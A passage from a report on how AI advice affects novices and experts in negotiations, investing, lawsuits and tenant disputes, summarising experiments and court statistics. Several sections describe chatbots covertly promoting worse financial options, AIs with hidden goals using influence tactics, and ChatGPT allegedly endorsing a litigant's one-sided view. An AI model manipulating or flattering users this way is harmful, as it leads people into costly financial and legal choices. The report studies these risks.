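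These results are compatible with the farming trial, because the hiring test contained mistakes for an expert to find and the choice between two sound measures of productivity did not. With 20 people the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows why counting finished work can favour novices. A beginner who completes a negotiating plan in ten minutes may look more capable than a veteran who is still checking theirs.

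### A chatbot that promotes the worse option

A task can have a right answer that people struggle to see. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants set up a savings plan and choose between two funds that followed the same virtual index. One fund charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the savings at the end. For a contribution of x, the investor ends up with:

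(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both funds, so which one is better depends on how much the investor pays in, not on what the market does. Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and 4% at the end, while fund B charges $4 per purchase and 1% at the end. The table shows what is left of one contribution if the market doesn't move.

| Contribution | Fund A | Fund B |
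|---|---|---|
| $50 | $47.04 | $45.54 |
| $100 | $95.04 | $95.04 |
| $200 | $191.04 | $194.04 |

Participants could have used a shortcut to check which fund was better, by converting the purchase fee to a percentage of the contribution and adding the final fee. For a $50 contribution, fund A costs 2% plus 4%, or 6%, and fund B costs 8% plus 1%, or 9%, so A is better. A car buyer can likewise check a chatbot's advice when it suggests an opening offer above the buyer's target.

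Some participants chose without advice. Others could talk to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, with instructions to promote one fund at random. When it promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing that fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share was 29.3 points lower. If q is the proportion of the time that such a chatbot promotes the better fund, it helps on average only if:

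23.6q > 29.3(1 − q)

This requires q to be above about 55%. An honest chatbot that usually gets the comparison right would easily meet this requirement, but one whose owner earns more from the worse fund might not.

The chatbot was about as persuasive as before when participants knew about a conflict of interest. In this version, the chatbot came from the investor's bank, which would profit from one choice. Compared with ordinary people paid to promote a fund, it drew an additional 9.9 percentage points of participants to the better fund and 13.6 points to the worse one. Participants who worked as financial advisers were more persuasive than these people but less persuasive than the chatbot.

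Greubel and colleagues think the chatbot argued more persuasively than people did. Part of their evidence is a score that GPT-5 mini gave each conversation, so the model was rating its own arguments as well as people's. The main comparisons are between types of adviser, so they don't show whether inexperienced investors were easier to mislead than experienced ones.

People may also like an adviser that misleads them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three AIs. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones, such as a fitness tracker that locked the buyer into a subscription. One AI was neutral, and the other two had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. One of those two also used established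 influence tactics.

The two misleading advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option by about five to eight times. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of people would prefer the worse option anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises the share to about 56%. In the financial decisions, the shift was up to 38 percentage points. Yet 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two misleading advisers helpful in those decisions, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A negotiator's satisfaction with her chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its advice was good, and the same was true for the employees who couldn't tell a stronger agent from a weaker one.

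### Who gains from AI help

Researchers have also measured whether AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers. The experiment most relevant to negotiation advice is *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), by Otis, Clarke and colleagues. They followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. Some received a business guide, and the others could ask an AI mentor based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp.

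The mentor's average effect was near zero. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with it, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If one owner had been earning $100 a week and another $50, changes of that size would give them $115 and $46, and the gap would grow from $50 to $69.

The comparison group had a guide to read, much as some participants in the Trucey experiment had a handbook, so low performers may have done worse with the mentor than with written advice, but not worse than with no help. Otis and colleagues initially suggested that low performers did worse because they asked about harder problems. Owners also had to choose which suggestions to act on, and weaker owners may choose badly. Low performers weren't necessarily inexperienced either, since a shop can do badly under an owner with 20 years in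 the trade.

An AI tool narrowed the experience gap in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI that suggested replies to customers. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled ones became slightly faster but lost a little quality, which accounts for part of the narrowing.

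Whether GPT-4 helped management consultants depended on the task. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave it to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, below-average performers improved their scores by 43% and above-average performers by 17%. On another task, chosen because the model's output would mislead people, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without.

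| Study | Work | Weaker performers | Stronger performers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer support | Faster and better | Slightly faster, slightly lower quality | Narrower |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consulting tasks that suited the model | 43% better | 17% better | Narrower |
| Otis and colleagues | Running a small business | 8% worse | 15% better | Wider |

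All three experiments used models that are now old. A current model could probably handle the consulting task that misled people in 2023, though it would have its own weaknesses. The differences between kinds of work are likely to hold for longer than the exact percentages.

Customer-support agents deal with many similar problems, and the AI had learned from the company's past conversations, including those of its best agents. A new agent could often send its suggestions unchanged and so benefit from experienced colleagues' skill. AI can give any shop owner several plausible ideas, but she has to judge which one fits her customers, savings and location, and acting on a bad one costs money. Stronger performers can therefore gain more from AI in that kind of work.

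Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people with expertise in the field they were working in succeeded more often. People chose their own tasks, so experts may have succeeded partly because they chose more realistic ones.

A study of second-hand shopping comes closer to bargaining. In *Pocket Expert or Placebo?*, DuBois and Guzman (2026) planned to have about 100 people choose among listings for used electronics, with half of the people getting help from a language model. The researchers would check whether the model made people respond more like ten hired scam experts to warning signs, such as requests to pay outside the website. The experts would work without AI, so the experiment could show whether novices with a model approach unaided experts, but not whether experts with the same model would move further ahead.

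### What changes when there is an opponent

The experiments on wrong advice carry over best to mistakes that someone who knows the subject can see. A veteran aid worker who notices the danger in handing over a patient list is much like an experienced radiologist who sees that a suggested grade doesn't fit the image. The radiologists' results suggest that the aid worker would catch more such mistakes than a newcomer, but would still miss some.

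Decisions in a negotiation only occasionally have a clearly correct answer. If a chatbot told the Honda buyer to pay $13,600, it would be wrong, because her limit is $13,500. Whether she should name a price first is more like the choice between two measures of farm productivity. Researchers could not mark either answer as an error, but they could randomly assign which one the chatbot favors and compare the resulting deals.

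A seller also responds to a buyer's mistakes, accepting those that favour him and refusing the others. A mammogram doesn't respond to the radiologist, so errors in both directions remain in the results. Suppose a chatbot's suggested prices for the Honda are equally likely to be too high or too low. If the buyer offers $12,400, which is below the seller's limit, he refuses and she can try again, but if she offers $13,400, he accepts at once. Her mistakes don't average out because the offers that are too high become deals and the ones that are too low don't.

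The opponent may even supply the adviser. A landlord's website or an online marketplace could offer tenants or buyers an assistant, as the bank did in the savings experiment, and a notice about whose interests it serves might do little to protect them. Unlike an experienced tenant, who would know what rent to expect, a newcomer might have no other figure to compare with the assistant's.

A model's leanings create a further risk when many people use it. The farming trial's researchers warn that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus, according to IT之家. In a negotiation, predictable advice also helps the other side. If a popular chatbot usually advises job candidates to accept the second offer, an employer can learn this by asking the same chatbot and then make a low second offer.

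## Reports from lawsuits, pay talks and diplomacy

People usually consult a chatbot about a real negotiation in private, so most reports of what happened come from the lawyers, judges and mediators who dealt with these people afterwards. The fullest reports concern lawsuits, many of which end in a negotiated settlement. *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (Olson, 2026) gives figures for American employment cases from the legal analytics company Lex Machina. More than three-quarters of cases settled when the worker had a lawyer, but fewer than 30% did when the worker had none ("pro se").

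In a 2026 survey by the legal software company Clio, nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer (Davies, 2026, *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*).

### Lawyers' complaints about their clients

In November 2026, lawyers said that clients' use of AI was making cases harder to settle, according to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*. They complained that AI gave clients unrealistic expectations, introduced inaccurate or irrelevant case law and made clients second-guess their lawyers more often. In *The impact of AI on employee disputes and strategies for management*, the British law firm Walker Morris also blames AI for unrealistic expectations among employees.

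Tavish Brown, a Boston lawyer who represents employers, told Olson how a chatbot might lead a claimant to expect too much. If she asks it for the average jury award in discrimination cases, it may average cases from all over the country and ignore her salary, how long she was out of work and which court will hear her case. She may then refuse to accept less than that figure.

Even an accurate average would mislead her if she forgot that she could lose. A rough walk-away point for a claimant is:

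chance of winning × likely award − cost of continuing

Suppose a worker has a 30% chance of winning $300,000 at a trial that would cost her $30,000. She should reject any settlement below $60,000. If the employer judges her chances the same way and would spend $60,000 on its defence, it should pay up to $150,000 to settle. Any sum between $60,000 and $150,000 leaves both sides better off than a trial would. But if the worker overlooks the risk of losing and values her case at $300,000, she will turn down every offer the employer could sensibly make.

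Brown also described a negotiation over indemnity, the duty to cover another party's losses. His opponent, apparently relying on AI, insisted that no such duty existed because the contract had no indemnity clause. But the dispute also involved claims outside the contract, where the duty can arise without a clause. Brown thought his opponent hadn't known enough to mention this to the AI. As the opposing lawyer, Brown couldn't appear to give the other side legal advice, so the talks stalled over the mistake.

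In the best-known case of a client doubting her lawyer, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and later questioned the deal. Product Law Perspective's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT allegedly endorsed her distrust of her lawyer and helped her try to reopen the case, and that more than 60 filings followed. It says she didn't go back to her lawyer with her questions, but Pierga's *GPT, Esquire* (2026) says she raised her concerns with him and he rejected them.

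The allegations come from Nippon, which is suing OpenAI. If they are accurate, ChatGPT was too agreeable to someone who gave it only her side of the dispute. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026).

### Reasons to doubt the complaints

Lawyers can lose work to chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that many clients now want a lawyer only to review and revise. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom says that allowing only lawyers to practise law protects the quality of advice but can also prop up lawyers' earnings. Employers' lawyers have a different interest. Their clients pay less when a worker lowers her demand, so they may call a demand unrealistic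 when it is only expensive.

Lawyers also notice AI mainly when it causes trouble. *When the client brings ChatGPT to the consultation* (Hatley, 2026) describes family-law clients who arrive with their own custody proposals and plans for dividing assets. A client whose chatbot suggested a sensible figure might accept a fair offer without mentioning the chatbot.

Some clients may be right to question their lawyers. Suppose a lawyer who keeps a third of any settlement advises a client to accept $90,000 from her employer, when another 40 hours of work would raise the offer to $105,000. The client would gain $10,000 from that work, but the lawyer would earn only $5,000. A chatbot would help her by prompting her to ask whether the employer would pay more, even if the question irritated her lawyer.

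### Judges and mediators

Judges don't earn fees from litigants, so their complaints carry more weight. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim that ChatGPT often gives people without lawyers wrong advice about what their case is worth in settlement talks. One plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a shop wanted $700,000, far more than the case was worth. When Goddard asked whether the figure came from ChatGPT, the plaintiff mumbled, "Well …". Goddard explained the law and suggested a lower amount.

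Maritza Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, sees cases invented by AI, but she also sees benefits. She told Kim that AI makes the arguments of people without lawyers easier to understand. They used to answer timidly when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence, but now they rehearse with a chatbot and answer confidently.

The help may disappear when the user has to speak without the chatbot. Alexandra Thaler, another Boston lawyer, told Olson about a claimant with a mental illness who had emailed her dozens of times in 24 hours. He then sent a clear message with bullet points, and she finally understood what he needed. Their mediation went badly, presumably because he couldn't use AI during it. The case settled, but Thaler thought it would have settled sooner if he had received advice during the session.

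An experienced mediator may also be wrong to doubt a chatbot. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a landlord-tenant dispute in which the mediator, Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose. It suggested $275,000, which he thought was more than the tenant would pay. Without revealing the number, he got both sides to agree to accept it if they remained deadlocked. They resumed talks and settled at $270,000.

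The two sides didn't know the figure, so it couldn't have anchored their offers directly. But this is only one success, and a mediator is less likely to publicise a case in which the chatbot's figure was useless.

The Civil Mediation Council, a British mediators' body, wants people to disclose when they cite an AI prediction of a dispute's outcome in negotiations. In its *CJC AI Consultation Response* (2026), it says mediators and the other side need to know this, and possibly which tool was used, to question the prediction properly. Disclosure could also help a beginner, because the mediator might spot a fact that the beginner had not known to give the AI.

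Asking a chatbot for advice can also expose a negotiator's position. She may tell it the lowest settlement she would accept, and American courts disagree about whether the other side can demand to see such conversations. Kim reports that on the same day in February 2026, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT conversations of a woman who had no lawyer, while one in New York refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had made with Claude. A beginner may not realise that she has put in writing a figure that an experienced negotiator would guard closely.

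### What court records can add

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. The share involving people without lawyers rose from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in 2025. The table shows how these people's cases ended, counting only those resolved within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
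| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy consider the pattern broadly stable. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that results may have improved, since people lose less often and settle more. But dismissals rose, so losses and dismissals together fell only from 79% to 76%.

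The number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. It grew faster than the share of cases that settled because people without lawyers brought many more cases. AI may have helped some of them sue and then settle, but rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement could also have driven people to court, according to the response from Georgetown. The records don't identify who used AI, and they count all settlements the same, however bad the price.

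British figures also give little sign that AI has made settlement harder in general. Most workers must notify Acas, a public conciliation service, before they take an employer to a tribunal. Demand for its services rose by 27% in the year to March 2026, and some people suspect AI is the reason, according to didlaw's *Why has there been such a huge increase in notifications to Acas* (2026). Yet Acas reported a record success rate of 80%, which in its *Statistical bulletin* is the share of cases that did not go to a hearing in the first three months of 2026. That share could include workers who gave up as well as those who got a fair deal.

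Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, comes closer to comparing people by experience, in this case of going to court. Cohen-Sasson looked for complaints that resembled AI writing, with sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favour. The main comparison covered complaints written by people without lawyers and without a court form, in civil rights cases and a group of other statutory cases. Among those that resembled AI writing, 79.4% came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the rest.

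The complaints that resembled AI writing had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. But courts dismissed 61.1% of them and 53.6% of the others. Chatbots may have misled the people who filed them, or helped people file weak cases they would otherwise have abandoned. Wins were too rare to compare, with three in 47 judgments for one group and 28 in 333 for the other.

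This suggests that newcomers to court are more likely to let AI draft their complaints, but it doesn't show that they are more likely to accept bad advice about a settlement. Someone who wrote her own complaint and then asked a chatbot what the case was worth would count as not using AI.

Lawyers choose which cases to take, and many of the people they turn away have claims that an employer sees little reason to settle. This can explain why people without lawyers settle less often, even if AI has no effect.

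### Tools for tenants without lawyers

In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). More than half of the tenants never filed an answer to the lawsuit. Without a chatbot, many of them would realistically get no advice. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *Scaling justice* (2026), the design instructor Demetrios Karis compares keeping AI from such people to withholding life-saving medicine because it might have side effects.

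Ohio State University's JusticeTech programme has built Better Said, a tool for an early stage of housing disputes, when a tenant first asks for a repair. It has been public since 25 March 2026. The tenant describes the problem in her own words, and a language model turns this into a polite letter that sets out the facts and the solution she wants. She can send the letter by certified mail and later use it as evidence that she tried to resolve the problem, according to Moritz College of Law's *Better Said*.

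The students who built Better Said reviewed the tone and structure of its letters and added safeguards against giving legal advice. The safeguards reduce the risk of bad advice but also limit how much the tool can help. A tenant who doesn't know she could ask for a rent reduction may ask only for a repair, even if her letter is well written.

The programme is also developing a platform where landlords and tenants can negotiate by message before the landlord files for eviction, because a filing can make it harder for the tenant to find work or another home. Either side can press a button to bring in a mediator from the county court. The team also plans a budgeting tool to help tenants work out what they can afford, according to Ohio State University's *JusticeTech uses AI to address eviction crisis*. That would help a tenant find her walk-away point and avoid a repayment plan she can't keep.

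The figures published so far measure need, but don't show whether a tenant who uses either tool gets a better deal. The court's self-help centre had more than 34,000 visitors in 2024, about 25,000 of them with housing problems. The programme has also helped build a large dataset on evictions and debt, according to Moritz College of Law's *Featured Projects*, which lists the negotiation platform as still in development.

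*Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*, from the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, reports on an earlier tool. Researchers in Arizona gave tenants a link to a website where they could look up their case, explore possible defences and have court forms filled in automatically. The website did not improve attendance or results. Getting the link made Hispanic tenants more likely to receive an eviction order, and made tenants of corporate landlords less likely to have the landlord drop the case. The help described did not include an AI advisor, but the result shows that a structured tool can leave some users worse off, which is why such tools need testing.

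Stanford University researchers plan to test three AI tools with the Los Angeles court. One will help court staff find legal errors before a tenant loses by default, another will direct people to legal help, and the third is a platform for resolving disputes online. The researchers are already running a randomised trial of clearer notices and text reminders. A similar trial of the dispute platform could compare the terms tenants get with and without it, with separate results for tenants facing their first eviction case and those who have faced one before.

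### Why these reports can't measure over-reliance

Goddard's account suggests that the plaintiff who wanted $700,000 relied too heavily on ChatGPT, but the plaintiff never plainly said that the figure came from it. Nobody knows how many other people got an inflated figure and ignored it, so we can't tell from this case how often people follow such advice.

It is also hard to say how wrong the advice was. Goddard knows far more than the plaintiff about what such cases are worth, but a claimant may open high on purpose, just as the Honda buyer opens low. If the plaintiff would have settled for much less, $700,000 was a poor opening demand but not a mistake about the lowest acceptable offer. Without ChatGPT, the plaintiff might have asked for a modest sum, or for a million dollars after reading about someone else's case.

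In other kinds of negotiation, it is also hard to tell whether AI advice changed the outcome. An employee who asks a chatbot for advice and then gets a $3,000 raise can't tell whether her manager would have offered it anyway. The African delegates who used AI to prepare for climate talks in Bonn can say whether it helped them sort their priorities, but the outcome also depended on what other governments would accept.
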